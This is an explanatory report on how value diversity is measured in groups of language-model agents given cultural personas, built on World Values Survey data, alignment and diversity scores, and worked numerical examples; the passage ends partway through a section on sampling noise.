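# Value diversity in groups of AI agents grounded in different cultures

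## Cultures, value surveys and groups of AI agents

In AI research, value diversity is how much the agents in a group differ in their answers to the same questions about religion, politics, family and morals. The topic arose because researchers now give language models national or cultural identities and have several of them answer, discuss or vote together in place of people from those cultures. Most tests compare each agent separately with survey data from the country it represents. A group can do well on that comparison and still contain much less disagreement than the countries do.

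In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told five AI agents to answer as people from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand, with one agent per country. They chose these countries because their cultures differ widely. Each agent answered the same 223 value questions from an international survey without seeing the others' answers. The researchers then computed two scores. The alignment score compares each agent's answers with those of people from its assigned country and averages the five results. The diversity score measures how much the agents' answers differ from one another, without using the human answers. When all five agents ran on the same language model, their answers differed less than those of the five countries. This was true for all 18 models the researchers tested.

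### Agents and how they get a culture

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. In this literature, an agent is such a model run with its own instructions, and sometimes a memory, so that it answers or acts as one participant. The model an agent runs on is called its backbone. In a single-backbone system, all the agents run on the same model and differ only in their instructions. A mixed-backbone system uses several models, as would happen if users in different countries each picked their own. The instructions usually sit in the system prompt, which is text the model receives before any question.

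In a system prompt of two short sentences, Xu and colleagues name the respondent's country and ask for answers "based on typical cultural values" of that culture. A survey question follows, and the model has to return a single number. The researchers kept the prompt bare to measure what a model already associates with the word "Nigerian" rather than the effect of an elaborate description. By including the word "typical", they ask for the usual Nigerian answer rather than the answer of any particular Nigerian.

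*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) used detailed personas based on the records of about 1,200 real survey respondents, sampled across eight cultural regions. Each agent had one respondent's age, gender, country, urban or rural home, languages, schooling, work, religion and ethnicity, along with a summary of that person's values, an invented name and a biography of about 100 words. After every conversation, the system stored a summary and included it in the agent's later prompts as a memory.

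Language is another way to tie an agent to a culture. In *Multilingual Agent-Based World Modeling for Social Science*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled personas from 50 countries and gave each a native language, 28 languages in all. The agents write posts on a simulated social network in their own languages, and the software translates each post before another agent reads it. The premise is that a model reasons somewhat differently in Japanese than in English. Zhang and colleagues also cite work that trains models on additional data, some of it synthetic, to bring them closer to particular cultures. Unlike an instruction, a persona or a language, this training changes the underlying model.

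### The World Values Survey

Nearly all of these studies base their account of human cultures on the World Values Survey. It grew out of the European Values Study in 1981 under the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, and national teams repeat it roughly every five years. For the seventh wave, the survey required an effective sample of 1,200 adults in countries of more than two million people, and 1,500 in very large and varied ones such as China and Brazil. The teams had to translate the questionnaire into every language spoken by at least 15% of the population.

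The questionnaire for that wave has 290 items under 14 themes, according to the World Values Survey's release notice *3,...2,...1...We are LIVE!* (2020). They include 49 items on social capital and trust, 45 on social attitudes and stereotypes, 36 on political participation, 23 on ethical norms, 12 on religion and 10 on migration. Another 31 record demographic facts such as age, which leaves about 260 that bear on values. Xu and colleagues dropped 37 of these, which they treated as matters of daily life, leaving 223.

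Most answers lie on an ordered scale. One item asks respondents how important religion is in their life, with options from 1 (very important) through 2 (rather important) and 3 (not very important) to 4 (not at all important). In the American data, the most common answer is 1, chosen by 33.1% of respondents, according to *Important in life*, an entry in the catalogue of the International Household Survey Network (IHSN). In the German data, IHSN reports that the most common answer is 3, chosen by 35.2%. (Both percentages come from raw counts, without the weights that correct for uneven sampling.) If an American and a German agent both answer 2, each is only one step away from its country's most common answer, but the two-step difference between the countries has disappeared.

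Published papers give different counts of the countries in the seventh wave. Xu and colleagues give 57, surveyed between 2017 and 2020, while Atif and colleagues give 66. The final figure is 66 countries and territories, with 97,220 respondents and a nominal survey period of 2017 to 2022, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS/EVS Joint 2017 file* (2024). The figure of 57 probably comes from a 2022 release, which lists 57 places. That list lacks India, Great Britain and the Netherlands, which are among the 19 cultures that Xu and colleagues study, so their data must come from a later release than their count. India was added only in the final update of April 2024, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*.

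The slip does not affect the five-agent example, because all five of those surveys took place between December 2017 and February 2020, according to the fieldwork table in the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* from GESIS, a German social science archive. It does matter if the wider set of 19 is read as describing a single moment, since the Kenyan interviews date from 2021, the British and Dutch ones from 2022 and the Indian ones from 2023. The same table shows that Nigerians answered an interviewer in Hausa, Igbo or Yoruba, and that New Zealanders filled in a postal questionnaire. The five agents all received their instructions in English. The human data are also ageing, as an eighth wave of the World Values Survey began in January 2024 and is due to run through 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*.

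### Two summaries of human values

Social scientists have long looked for a few dimensions that summarise the more than two hundred separate answers. The best known summary of the World Values Survey is Inglehart and Christian Welzel's cultural map, which places every country on two axes. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart's values*, its questions cover the importance of God, whether abortion is ever justifiable, national pride, respect for authority, and whether children should learn obedience and religious faith or independence and determination. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first and are associated with low trust in other people, to self-expression values, which favour tolerance, participation and quality of life. Ten questions determine the position on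 both axes. Atif and colleagues used them to rate each of their personas as high, medium or low on each axis, so that two personas from the same country could hold different positions.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed a different scheme in 1992, with his own questionnaires. He distinguished ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranged them in a circle, in which neighbouring values are easy to pursue together and opposite ones conflict. People who value power highly, for example, tend to give less weight to universalism, the concern for the welfare of all people and of nature. Schwartz claimed that people everywhere recognise the ten values but rank them differently.

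Whether two agents count as different depends on how their answers are summarized. Two agents with the same coordinates on the Inglehart-Welzel map may still disagree on dozens of the 223 questions, such as those about immigration or surveillance. This disagreement shows up in a measure that uses all the answers, but not on the map.

### What such groups are for, and how many are in use

One purpose of these groups is to simulate populations. Zhang and colleagues ran groups of 100 user agents through 20 rounds of reading, posting and voting on questions such as whether foreign trade raises wages, in one case with agents from India, Japan and the United States. They also added agents that play news organisations to see how coverage changes opinion. Such an experiment is far cheaper than a panel survey in three countries. Its usefulness depends on whether the agents disagree roughly as people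 do, because a simulated public that starts out too uniform will give a misleading picture of how opinions converge.

A second use is deliberation across cultures. Atif and colleagues paired personas from different cultural backgrounds for private discussions of subjects such as water limits for farmers and changes to the retirement age. The discussions averaged about 15 turns. Xu and colleagues picked the groups of five with the lowest and highest diversity scores from their 19 cultures, and had the agents in each group vote on which of 13 public projects to fund. Both exercises depend on different cultures bringing different priorities, so they lose their purpose if the agents all share one outlook.

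Agents may also act for individual users who live in different countries. Zhang and colleagues describe OpenClaw, software that people use to create digital agents of themselves, and Moltbook, a social network where such agents meet. The mix of values in such a setting depends on who joins and which models they run, and nobody designs it.

Xu and colleagues open their paper by stating that multicultural systems of agents are "increasingly deployed in globally diverse settings", but they offer thin evidence for this. Nearly everything they cite is research on simulated groups. The one running service among their examples is Moltbook, where agents start from a user's identity rather than an assignment to represent a culture. Moltbook is therefore good evidence that agents with many different owners now mix in public, but it does little to show that any institution relies on a panel of cultural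 representatives. The best-known simulations that Zhang and colleagues list, a town of 25 agents and a set of 1,052 agents modelled on interviews with real people, are also research projects. For now, it seems fair to treat multicultural agent groups mainly as a research instrument. Their faults would matter more if companies or governments began to consult them.

### Three senses of pluralism

Research on pluralistic alignment aims to make AI systems reflect more than one set of values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) introduced the field's standard vocabulary, which distinguishes three things a pluralistic system might do.

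A system is Overton-pluralistic if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political positions that a public regards as acceptable. Formally, a model M must satisfy M(x) = W(x), where W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers to a question x, so it must give every reasonable answer and no others. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the edges of the window are hard to define. A system is steerable if it can take on a particular perspective when a user asks for it. Sorensen and colleagues call a system distributionally pluralistic if it is "well-calibrated to a given population in distribution". If a model calibrated to Americans were asked many times how important religion is, about a third of its answers would be "very important" and about a fifth would be "not at all important".

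Each agent needs to be steerable on its own, and the usual alignment test, which compares an agent with its country, measures this. *Beyond Alignment* relies on steerability for all five of its agents. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of how models follow the decision policies of different organisations, found that in one domain, models that differed widely in how well they followed the intended process reached similar accuracy in their final decisions. Survey answers are also final outputs, so an agent that picks the typical Mexican answer has not shown that it would reason or act from Mexican priorities in other situations.

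The Overton and distributional senses of pluralism can apply to a whole set of agents. Sorensen and colleagues suggest drawing several samples from a model to approximate the Overton window, and using five agents with different instructions is similar. Distributional pluralism is harder to achieve, because five agents that each give one typical answer cannot reproduce the split of opinion within Nigeria or Brazil. That takes many agents per country, or a model that varies its answers in the right proportions. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that anyone claiming pluralism has to state whose judgments they use as the reference, whether that is a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. The five-agent example uses countries, so it does not cover disagreement between Hausa and Igbo speakers.

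Value diversity as Xu and colleagues measure it is a looser requirement than either, because it depends only on how widely the agents' answers vary. A group could score high because some of its agents give answers that hardly anyone in any country would give, so the score is of little use without a check on alignment.

### Other kinds of diversity

Engineers who build teams of agents often want diversity in skills rather than values, because models with different strengths catch one another's mistakes. An agent that is strong at mathematics and one that is strong at programming may still express the same views on abortion and immigration.

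Wording can also distort measures of diversity. Lake et al. (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, examined the common observation that models give less varied responses after they are trained to be helpful. They found that much of the apparent loss came from the removal of poor answers and from longer responses that combine what the model would previously have spread across several. They recommend measuring variety in meaning separately from variety in wording. A multiple-choice survey avoids this problem when agents return only a number, because the wording can't vary.

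Demographic labels are particularly easy to mistake for diversity of values because the designer of a group can see them at a glance, but agents with different labels may not express different values. Atif and colleagues separated labels from values in their personas and assigned each agent's conversational style at random, reasoning that culture does not determine how a person argues. Each persona had a country, a religion and a biography, yet more than half failed to express the corresponding values from the first conversations.

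## How alignment and diversity are defined, and why one does not fix the other

Xu and colleagues compute both alignment and diversity from the option numbers that the agents return. Both scores are based on distances between lists of answers, so geometry limits which combinations of scores are possible, but these limits are very loose at the alignment levels that researchers have reported.

### The answer vector and the alignment score

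Suppose a group has N agents and each answers K questions. Agent i's answers form a list of K numbers, called its answer vector. With 223 questions, the vector is a point in a 223-dimensional space, and two agents that give the same answer to every question occupy the same point. Each culture also has a point in this space, called its cultural reference, whose coordinates are the most common answers in that country's survey data.

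To find the distance between two points x and y, take the difference on every question, square it, add up the squares and take the square root. Then divide by the largest value this could possibly have:

d(x, y) = √( Σ (x_k − y_k)² ) / √( Σ Δ_k² )

Here Δ_k is the number of options on question k minus one, so it is 3 for a question with four options. The distance is 0 if the two lists are identical and 1 if they sit at opposite ends of the scale on every question. An agent's alignment is one minus its distance from the reference μ of its own culture:

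Align(x, μ) = 1 − d(x, μ)

A group's alignment is the average of its agents' scores, which researchers often multiply by 100. The formula predates the work on groups. Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024) used it in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* to score a single model in 18 national roles, and they credit it to an earlier study of cultural dominance in language models.

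Squaring penalizes large errors more heavily, so an agent that misses by two steps on one question loses as much as an agent that misses by one step on four questions. It also gives more weight to questions with long scales. The World Values Survey mixes two-option questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, with ten-point questions, such as how important God is in the respondent's life. Complete disagreement adds 1 to the sum of squares on a two-option question, 9 on a four-option question and 81 on a ten-point question. A minority of ten-point questions can therefore dominate a score that covers all 223 questions.

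Other studies give every question the same weight. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) divides the gap on each question by the length of its scale and averages the results. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) applies the same method to European survey respondents and reports overall alignment between 0.581 and 0.745 for ten models. These figures are not directly comparable with Euclidean ones, because when all the scales have equal length, averaging the gaps never gives a lower alignment than Euclidean distance and usually gives a higher one.

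Both methods need answers that can be placed in order along a scale, but some survey questions don't have such answers. One question asks which national aim matters most for the next ten years: economic growth, strong defence forces, more say for people in their jobs and communities, or more beautiful cities and countryside. These options have no natural order, so the distance from option 1 to option 4 is meaningless. For unordered questions, Zhang, Xu and Zhang count only exact matches. Xu and colleagues treat all options as ordered by degree of support, so any unordered question among their 223 adds arbitrary distance.

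Alignment is also well above zero for an agent that answers at random. With four options per question, such an agent would score about 59 out of 100 if its culture's answers all lay in the middle of the answer scale, and about 38 if they all lay at the ends (own arithmetic). An alignment of 65 is therefore a much weaker result than 65% correct answers on an exam.

### Pairwise diversity

Pairwise diversity applies the same distance to the agents themselves and averages it over every pair:

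Diversity_P = average of d(x⁽ⁱ⁾, x⁽ʲ⁾) over all N(N − 1)/2 pairs

To give the score a point of comparison, Xu and colleagues replace each agent's answers with the reference for its culture and compute the score again. The result is the human reference level. For Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand, whose five agents form ten pairs, it is 44.07 out of 100.

A group of agents can be more diverse than the five cultures without representing anyone. Agents that choose their answers at random would have a pairwise diversity of about 53 on four-option questions and about 45 on ten-point ones (this report's calculation). The figure rises as the number of options falls, so random answers are more diverse than the five cultures on any mix of questions with up to ten options. This is why Zhang, Xu and Zhang always treat higher alignment as a closer match, but treat higher diversity as an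 improvement only while it brings the group closer to the differences found among people.

### Structural diversity

An average over pairs can hide that some agents are near copies of one another. Xu and colleagues therefore add a second measure, structural diversity, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest network that connects all the agents. Building the tree starts with a link between the two closest agents. Each step then adds the shortest remaining link between two agents that aren't already connected, directly or through other agents, until all the agents are connected. A group of N agents needs N − 1 links, and structural diversity is their average length.

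Two groups of three agents can have the same average pairwise distance but different structural scores. In the first group, two agents are 0.1 apart and the third is 0.6 from each of them, so the pairwise average is (0.1 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.433. In the second, every pair is 0.433 apart, which gives the same average. The structural score averages only the links in the tree. In the first group these are the 0.1 link and one of the 0.6 links, which average 0.35, while in the second they are two links of 0.433, which average 0.433. The first group scores lower because it contains little more than two distinct outlooks.

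Structural diversity can equal pairwise diversity but never exceed it, because the minimum spanning tree is the shortest tree that connects all the agents, and the average link length over all possible connecting trees equals the average distance between pairs. The gap between the two scores therefore indicates how unevenly the agents are spread. For the five human cultures, structural diversity is 39.37, fairly close to the pairwise 44.07. The first figure is the average of the tree's four links, so the other six distances average 47.2 (own arithmetic). The five cultures are not far from equally spaced.

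Xu and colleagues mostly report the pairwise score, which they find easier to interpret. They describe the structural score as sharper because, in their view, many of the distances it leaves out are redundant. That is right for near copies, but the longest distances can matter a great deal. If three agents lie on a straight line with 0.433 between neighbours, their structural diversity is 0.433, the same as for three agents that are all 0.433 from one another, even though the two at the ends of the line are 0.866 apart. If four agents form two identical pairs 0.6 apart, pairwise diversity is 0.4 but structural diversity is only 0.2, so a sharply divided group looks nearly uniform on the structural score. The two scores are best read together, and structural scores are comparable only between groups of the same size, because extra agents tend to fill the gaps and shorten the links.

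### Two cultures and four questions

A small example shows how little alignment determines diversity. Two cultures, A and B, answer four questions with four options each. The most common answers are 1, 2, 1, 2 in culture A and 3, 4, 3, 4 in culture B. The cultures differ by two steps on every question, so the numerator is √(4 × 2²) = 4. The largest possible value is √(4 × 3²) = 6, so the distance between the cultures is 4/6 = 0.667. The table compares three groups of two agents with these references.

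| Group | Agent for culture A | Agent for culture B | Alignment | Pairwise diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 3, 4, 3, 4 | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| Collapsed | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Swapped on question 4 | 1, 2, 1, 4 | 3, 4, 3, 2 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Exaggerated | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.764 | 1.000 |

In the collapsed group, both agents answer halfway between the two cultures. Each is one step from its reference on all four questions, a distance of 2/6, so alignment is 0.667. Their answers are identical, so diversity is zero.

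The agents in the swapped group match their cultures on three questions. On the fourth, the agent for culture A answers 4 and the agent for culture B answers 2, the reverse of what people in those cultures say. Each agent is off by two steps, which again gives a distance of 2/6 and an alignment of 0.667. Diversity equals the human reference level. If question 4 were about immigration, these agents would disagree in a debate as much as people from the two cultures do, but each would argue the other culture's position.

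The exaggerated group pushes each culture to its end of the scale. It has the highest alignment of the three groups, at 0.764, but its agents differ from one another 1.5 times as much as the real cultures do. A user who ranked the groups by either alignment or diversity would therefore choose this one. They would see that its diversity is too high only by comparing it with the human level of 0.667.

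The collapsed and swapped groups tie partly because of squaring. Under Zhang, Xu and Zhang's scoring, swapping one question out of four gives an alignment of 0.833, compared with 0.667 for the collapsed group. But if the agents swap two questions, alignment falls to 0.667 and diversity stays at 0.667, so the groups tie again. The choice of formula changes how much swapping can go undetected, but no formula of this type prevents undetected swapping altogether.

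Detecting a swap requires information about how answers to different questions are correlated. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) criticises the usual scores for treating questions as independent when people's answers to them are correlated. It proposes computing the correlation between every pair of questions for both the human respondents and the model, then measuring how much the two sets of correlations differ. In the example, the answers to questions 1 and 4 both rise from culture A to culture B, but in the swapped group one rises and the other falls, so their correlation has the wrong sign.

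Some researchers check instead whether the right cultures lie close together. Xu, Leng and colleagues found that the survey answers of their 18 countries form two clusters, one of North America, western Europe and Oceania, and the other of the countries from South America, eastern Europe, Asia and Africa. When they simply told the model Llama 3 which culture to answer for, its answers blurred this division. *The Culture Within* (2026) makes a similar comparison for 903 pairs of countries, using distances between a model's internal states rather than between its answers. These distances have rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.54 with the survey distances, while geographical distance alone has a correlation of 0.25. This kind of check would catch a group in which the Brazilian agent is too close to the Chinese one, but not a group in which the two are swapped, because the distance between them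 is still correct.

### How much alignment guarantees

As Xu and colleagues note, if every agent matched its culture perfectly, the agents' answers would be identical to the cultural references, and their diversity would equal the human reference level. How quickly this guarantee weakens as alignment falls can also be derived from their formulas. Their paper does not do this, so the inequality below is this report's own arithmetic.

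Call the distance between an agent and its culture the agent's shortfall, e, which equals one minus its alignment. The direct route between two agents can't be longer than a detour through their two cultures:

d(agent i, agent j) ≤ e_i + d(culture i, culture j) + e_j

This is the triangle inequality, applied twice. It works in the other direction too, since the direct route between the cultures can't be longer than the detour through the agents. The distance between two agents therefore differs from the distance between their cultures by at most e_i + e_j. Now average over all pairs. Every agent appears in the same number of pairs, so the average of e_i + e_j is twice the average shortfall, which gives:

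| Diversity_P − human reference level | ≤ 2 × (1 − Alignment)

The most diverse of the 18 single-backbone groups that Xu and colleagues measured has a pairwise diversity of 36.12, about 8 points below the human value of 44.07. Alignment alone would rule out a gap that large only if it were about 96 out of 100 or higher. At an alignment of 90, diversity could still be up to 20 points above or below the human value. Below about 78, the inequality allows a diversity of zero.

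For groups of two, no tighter guarantee is possible, because the collapsed group in the table reaches the limit exactly. Its alignment is 0.667, so twice its shortfall is 0.667, and it has lost all 0.667 of the human diversity. Structural diversity has a weaker guarantee. It can differ from its human level by up to twice the worst agent's shortfall, rather than twice the average shortfall, because most links of the tree may run through the worst agent.

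The same reasoning applies to the scoring in Zhang, Xu and Zhang, which also obeys the triangle inequality. The human diversity level in their data is 37.9, so their alignment score would have to exceed about 81 to rule out a total collapse of diversity.

### How well a collapsed group can score

One answer cannot be as close to five cultures as it can be to two, so the best score of a collapsed group is lower than 78, but still high. Suppose the five cultures are equally spaced, each 44.07 from every other, and all five agents give the average of the five references on every question. The distance from each of N equally spaced points to their common centre is the spacing multiplied by √((N − 1)/(2N)), which for five points is 44.07 × √0.4 = 27.9. Every agent then has an alignment of about 72, and the group's diversity is zero (own arithmetic).

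This figure assumes the cultures are equally spaced, which is only roughly true of the real ones, though no arrangement with the same average distance could raise the collapsed group above 78. It also leaves out rounding. An agent has to answer with a whole number, and the average of five answers is rarely a whole number. Rounding would lower alignment by about a point and a half if every question had four options, and by less on longer scales.

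Partial collapse lowers alignment even less. The next table shows the effect, with the same equal spacing, when every agent moves part of the way from its own culture towards the common average.

| Share of the way to the average | Alignment | Pairwise diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 44.1 |
| 18% | 95.0 | 36.1 |
| 50% | 86.1 | 22.0 |
| 100% | 72.1 | 0 |

When agents move halfway to the average, the group loses half of its diversity, but alignment is still 86, which would look excellent if each agent were tested alone.

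Xu, Leng and colleagues used the same formula to score the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and its averages over 18 countries stayed below 72. It averaged 66.2 when they told it only which culture to answer for, and 69.1 when they combined additional training with their best prompts. It scored higher for some countries, such as Canada, where it reached about 73 with the simple instruction. The 18 countries include four of the five cultures in Xu and colleagues' main experiment, all except Mexico. With the simple instruction, the model scored 60.7 for Brazil, 65.5 for China, 60.5 for Nigeria and 71.4 for New Zealand, an average of 64.5. An agent that ignored its assigned country and gave the average human answer of the five cultures would probably have scored higher.

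The comparison is rough because Xu, Leng and colleagues used 260 questions rather than 223, and the imaginary collapsed group has the advantage of being given the exact human average. Llama 3 is also a small model from 2024, so current models may well do better. Still, a group with no cultural differences can score in the 60s or low 70s on alignment.

The low alignment scores also indicate that the models make other errors besides shrinking the differences between cultures. In the table, a group whose agents have only drifted towards a common average still has an alignment of 95 when its diversity has fallen to 36. A model that scores 65 must also be placing cultures in the wrong positions, as in the swapped group, or varying its answers at random. Both errors lower alignment, and random variation also raises measured diversity.

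Diversity has collapsed almost completely in practice. Zhang, Xu and Zhang trained six small open models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, then tested them by having them answer as individual respondents. One trained version of Mistral reached an alignment of 69.9 but a diversity of only 5.0, compared with 37.9 for humans. In one version of Gemma 2, alignment rose by about two points while diversity fell from 17.5 to 0.5, so the model gave almost the same answers for every country.

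Zhang, Xu and Zhang's explanation is that the models fall back on common or safe answers. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of the human respondents chose "trust somewhat", while nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" every time. Zhang, Xu and Zhang regard this as a compromise that stays close to most respondents. Their explanation fits only partly, because an option chosen by more than half of the respondents has the smallest average gap to all the answers, so the models would have been better aligned if they had chosen "trust somewhat". A collapsed group can become more aligned without finding the best single answer if its answers before training were worse.

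The formulas also do not determine how the two scores correlate across models. Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation between alignment and diversity across 18 models (−0.12), while Zhang, Xu and Zhang found a strong negative correlation across six models before training (−0.909).

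## What counts as human diversity, and other ways to measure it

Whether groups of agents are less diverse than people depends on how researchers measure human diversity. Xu and colleagues use the mode, the most common answer to each question in each country. Earlier alignment studies did the same, and the mode suits a prompt that asks for typical answers. But other summary statistics from the same interviews can put two countries much closer together or further apart.

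### Mode, mean and distribution

Suppose a survey asks whether the state should pay for religious schools, with options from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). The table shows invented results for three countries.

| Country | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40% | 10% | 15% | 35% | 1 | 2.45 |
| Q | 35% | 15% | 10% | 40% | 4 | 2.55 |
| R | 10% | 45% | 35% | 10% | 2 | 2.45 |

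People in P and Q gave nearly the same answers. Both countries have two large opposing camps, and if 10% of people in P changed their answers, the results would be identical. Yet their modes are at opposite ends of the scale, so a comparison of modes puts the two countries as far apart as possible. P and R have the same mean, so a comparison of means finds no difference between them, even though R is a country of moderates and 55% of people in P would have to change their answers to match it.

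A comparison of whole distributions avoids both errors. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Western, Educated, Industrial, Rich, and Democratic (WEIRD) Psychology*, proposed a measure of the cultural distance between societies, the cultural fixation index, and used it to calculate distances from the United States and from China. The index adapts a statistic from population genetics and treats the answers to a question like the variants of a gene. Let H be the chance that two people drawn at random give different answers. H_S is the average of this chance within each country, and H_T is the chance when the countries are pooled in equal parts. In its simplest form, the index for one question is:

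F = (H_T − H_S) / H_T

F is 0 if the countries have identical distributions, and it rises as more of the disagreement is between countries rather than within them. For P and R, H_S is 0.670 and H_T is 0.749, so F is 0.105.

| Pair | Distance between modes | Distance between means | Share who would have to change their answer | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 1.00 | 0.03 | 10% | 0.004 |
| P and R | 0.33 | 0.00 | 55% | 0.105 |
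| Q and R | 0.67 | 0.03 | 55% | 0.102 |

The mode ranks P and Q as the most distant pair, while the fixation index ranks them as by far the closest. The simple form of the index ignores the order of the options, so it can handle unordered questions such as the one about national aims, but it treats a move from 1 to 2 the same as a move from 1 to 4.

The index would be risky as the only measure for agents. Suppose a model always answers 2 when it plays a Brazilian and always answers 3 when it plays a Chinese person. Answers don't vary within either country, so H_S is 0 and F is 1, the maximum, even though the two agents are only one step apart. A model with too little variation within countries can therefore get a high F even when the differences between countries are small.

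### Variation within countries and between them

A national mode leaves out the many disagreements among people in the same country. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, pooled 558 studies that used the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's framework, which scores people on individualism, acceptance of unequal power, avoidance of uncertainty, and preference for achievement and competition over care and quality of life. Across 32 countries and regions, 79 to 84% of the variation in these values was within countries rather than between them.

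Each data point in that analysis is the average of a group of respondents, such as the students or managers in one study. Averaging hides differences within each group, so the share of variation within countries is probably even larger for individuals. Earlier research that Taras and colleagues cite supports this. In one reanalysis of Hofstede's data, country explained 1 to 7% of the variation in survey answers, and Hofstede himself reported 4.2%.

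Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. The largest of their three datasets, the World Values Survey, had 84,887 respondents in 62 countries. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence. Only conformity values varied as one would expect if people in each country shared a system of meanings that people in other countries did not. Fischer and Schwartz ruled out differences in how people use answer scales as the explanation. Agents that accurately represent different cultures should therefore agree on many questions.

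Researchers still have reasons to use countries as units. Taras and colleagues point out that schools, media and political institutions have traditionally followed national borders, and that people who live under the same institutions may come to share values. Many of the economic and social statistics that researchers want to relate to culture also exist only for countries. But migration and international media weaken the link between country and culture, and many borders never followed cultural lines. Taras and colleagues give the example of Nigeria, which Britain created in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience.

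Other groupings sometimes account for more of the variation in values than countries do. In the same analysis, seven categories of occupation accounted for about half of the variation in acceptance of unequal power. Taras and colleagues suggest that a Manhattan lawyer may share more work values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away. The occupation figure probably overstates how much occupation matters for individuals, because many studies survey people in one line of work and the analysis uses only their average.

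Differences between countries can be real even when people within each country vary widely. If individual answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of about 33 points, the mean of 1,200 respondents has a standard error of about one point, so even modest national differences are clearly detectable. Country is a reasonable unit for comparing averages, but a weak predictor of what any one person thinks.

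### How much the reference level depends on the mode

These shares also allow a rough estimate of what the human reference level would be if it used means instead of modes. The estimate again uses a standard deviation of a third of the scale for individual answers, slightly less than if people picked options at random. If a share s of the variance lies between countries, the typical distance between two national means is √(2s)/3, which is about 21 out of 100 when s is 20% and about 9 when s is 4% (own arithmetic). The level from modes for the five countries in the main experiment is 44.07, close to the distance of about 42 that the same method gives for two people drawn at random from one country when s is 20%.

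The true level of human diversity for these five countries, computed from country means, is probably higher than 21, because Xu and colleagues chose them for their differences and because countries may differ more on religion than on work values. Even so, the 18 single-backbone groups scored between 20.44 and 36.12, so some or all of them might match or exceed that level.

That would not show that the agents are diverse enough. A fair comparison would also use means for the agents, by asking each one the same question many times, and this would lower their scores too. Eriksson and colleagues, whose survey experiment is described in the next section, compare means and also find compression, which is a model's tendency to show smaller differences between cultures than surveys of people do. Using the mode instead of the mean therefore changes the size of the gap in points, but does not seem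 to change the direction of the result.

Models also understate disagreement within countries. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 12 models with World Values Survey answers from ten countries and territories, including Ghana, Japan, Jordan and Sweden. The researchers measured spread as the variance of the answers divided by the largest variance the scale allows, which occurs when half the people choose each end. Models told to answer as a typical person from a country gave answers that were far less spread out than those of its people. Personas that described the values of real respondents increased the spread, but a large gap remained.

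Abels and colleagues then widened the spread without moving the mean. Suppose a model gives the four options probabilities of 5, 80, 10 and 5%, with a mean of 2.15. Flattening them gives about 13, 54, 19 and 13%, but also pulls the mean towards the middle of the scale, to 2.33. A second step shifts probability towards the lower options until the mean returns to 2.15, giving about 18, 57, 16 and 9%. Together, the two steps roughly double the variance (own example). In their tests, this method brought the models' spread much closer to that of people. They set the amount of flattening for each question using only the other questions.

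The correction does not change the distances between national means, so a model could reproduce the disagreement within Ghana and within Japan and still place the two countries too close together. But the correction would tend to raise pairwise diversity in a system where one agent per country answers once, because agents with flatter probabilities give more random answers.

### The noise floor

A national mode summarizes the answers of more than a thousand people, whereas each agent in the main experiment answers each question once. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of answering 2 and a 40% chance of answering 3. Its most common answer, 2, is the proper counterpart of the human mode. If all 223 questions were like this, about 89 of the agent's answers would differ from its most common ones. Xu and colleagues list this mismatch as a limitation. Repeating each question and taking the agent's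 most common answer would largely remove it.

The human modes contain some chance variation too. With 1,200 respondents and two leading options at about a third each, a lead of less than five points could easily be due to sampling chance. Researchers could estimate this effect by splitting each country's respondents into random halves and measuring the distance between the two sets of modes.

Xu and colleagues estimated the noise on the agents' side by assigning all five agents to China. The agents shared a culture, a model and a set of questions, so any differences between their answers had to come from random sampling. The resulting diversity score is the noise floor. Across nine models, it ranged from 4.57 to 15.21 on pairwise diversity, with an average of about 10, and from 3.83 to 14.28 on structural diversity. (These are the figures in their appendix. The range in their main text, 6.98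 to 15.21, combines a structural score with a pairwise one.)

Part of this noise depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely answer. Xu and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 for models they reached through a company's interface and 0.6 for the Qwen and Llama models. Lower temperatures produce less noise, so the diversity scores of the two sets of models are not strictly comparable.

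Subtracting the floor from the diversity score would remove too much. Think of each answer as the agent's average answer plus a random deviation. The difference between two agents is then a cultural difference plus a random one. Squaring this sum gives the square of each part and a cross term, which is twice their product. The random part is positive about as often as it is negative, so the cross term averages out over many questions and only the squares remain:

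measured diversity² ≈ cultural diversity² + noise floor²

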